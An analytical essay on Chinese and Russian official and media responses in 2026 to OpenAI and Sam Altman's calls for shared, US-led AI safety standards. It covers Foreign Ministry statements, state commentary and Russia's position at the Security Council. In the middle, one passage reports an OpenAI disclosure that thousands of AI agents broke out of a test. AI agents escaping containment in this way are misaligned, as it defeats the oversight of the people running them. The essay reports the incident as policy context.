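The closest thing to an official reply to Altman came on 14 September 2026. A Reuters journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk for AI companies to slow down, and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo as warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest.

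In English this sounds like a rejection of warnings about AI. In the Chinese version, from Wu and Cao (2026), *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Guo objects to spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), a phrase that can also cover warnings about China. Chinese state television understood it that way, describing the question in Zhu and Wang (2026), *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, as one about American companies that called China's AI a threat. Guo was therefore probably answering Amodei's remark about China, not Altman's request for a slowdown.

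His second answer makes this more likely. When Bloomberg asked him to elaborate the next day, Guo said faster progress made it more important to improve safeguards against losing control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and said countries or companies could hardly find workable solutions alone, according to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

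OpenAI published its plan for US-led standards six days later, so Guo wasn't responding to it, but his answer conflicts with it. He accepted that people could lose control of AI, which is Altman's main reason for wanting common rules, but rejected the idea that one country or its companies should write them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define the standards. Guo's earlier remarks suggest it would not.

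China Daily published *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026) the day after OpenAI's plan appeared. The headline uses a formula that Guo and Mao had both used earlier in the year, so it is poor evidence that the article was a reply to the plan.

Chinese journalists reported Altman's own proposals without much hostility. Li's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* covered his call for shared safety standards as business news, including his view that global coordination would need governments but that companies should start without them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised his Security Council speech without criticism, and 凤凰网 carried his warning about any single country imposing its worldview. When Huxiu published Altman's Politico interview, its editors commented on his background as an investor, comparing his willingness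 to accept limited harm with a venture capitalist's willingness to lose money on most investments. They added that this approach is difficult because people can't tell at the start how bad a harmful event will get.

OpenAI's accidents may have impressed Chinese officials more than its speeches did. When the company disclosed that thousands of AI agents had broken out of a test, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control", ChinaTechNews reported. In Jervis's terms, the disclosure was an index of the danger, because a company has little reason to invent a story that makes it look careless. The disclosure could make China value a safety deal more without increasing its trust in Washington.

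China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, drew a less cooperative conclusion. In an essay published on 13 September, he warned that "certain countries" could use American AI models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised more cooperation on AI, especially with developing countries, but didn't mention talks with the United States.

The Foreign Ministry sounded warmer after Xi's visit to Washington. American officials had used "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" when describing the visit's results, and a reporter asked what China thought of the change. A spokesperson replied that China took the American position seriously, respected the wording and was ready to seek consensus, according to Beijing News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Some warmth was to be expected just after the two leaders had met, but the ministry was willing to be flexible over a word when the US government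 was the one using it.

That flexibility didn't extend to American-led groups. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting AI supply chains. In *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Zhang (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had repeated its objections to drawing ideological lines and forming closed "small circles". Zhang argued that taking part in AI governance shouldn't be a privilege that a few countries grant to others, and that a technologically strong country should provide public goods and not turn its advantage into a barrier to other countries' development.

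Zhang didn't mention OpenAI, but the objection applies directly to Altman's forum, which would offer American technology to countries that follow its rules. From Zhang's point of view, the offer that OpenAI sees as a reason to join is the barrier.

### Russia

Russian officials don't appear to have answered Altman by name, although he quoted Putin in the 2024 op-ed. The best guide to their view is the statement Russia's deputy representative made to the Security Council at the September meeting. According to Shang and Tan, he agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. He said any international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments.

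Altman's forum would fail at least the last condition, because he wanted independent experts and others to take part alongside governments. An agency with the power to restrict a Russian project would fail the first. Russia also has an alternative, because it is a member of the Chinese-led organisation.

Russian coverage is limited. ИноСМИ, a state-owned service that translates foreign articles, ran Altman's Politico interview under a headline claiming he had admitted that the AI giants were preparing "a terrible dirty trick". He made no such admission. The headline is evidence of little beyond what attracts Russian readers.

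### Which reading fits best

China doesn't appear to have publicly accepted or rejected OpenAI's forum. The lack of a public answer could mean that Beijing regards the proposal as lobbying, since the US government hasn't adopted it, or that no official has given it much thought.

On the broader question of who should govern AI, the record best fits the opening. Guo agreed that the danger was real, objected to leadership by single countries or companies, and offered the UN as an alternative. But China was already saying much the same in 2023, so OpenAI's proposals can't have caused this position.

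Chinese suspicion of containment clearly exists too, but it may be influencing policy less. China has often asked for relief from chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told ChinaTechNews that this condition might no longer be necessary, because Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models since April. If so, China could become easier to negotiate with as it catches up. Altman argued the opposite in 2024, when he wanted the United States to bargain from as far ahead as possible.

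OpenAI could learn more by publicly asking Washington to invite the China AI Safety and Development Association, which OpenAI's September plan left out, to help define an AI incident. This would reveal few secrets. If China refused an equal part in such limited work, the view that it is looking for an opening to cooperate would be much harder to defend. If the White House refused to send the invitation, Chinese officials would learn how much influence OpenAI's support for including them had in Washington.
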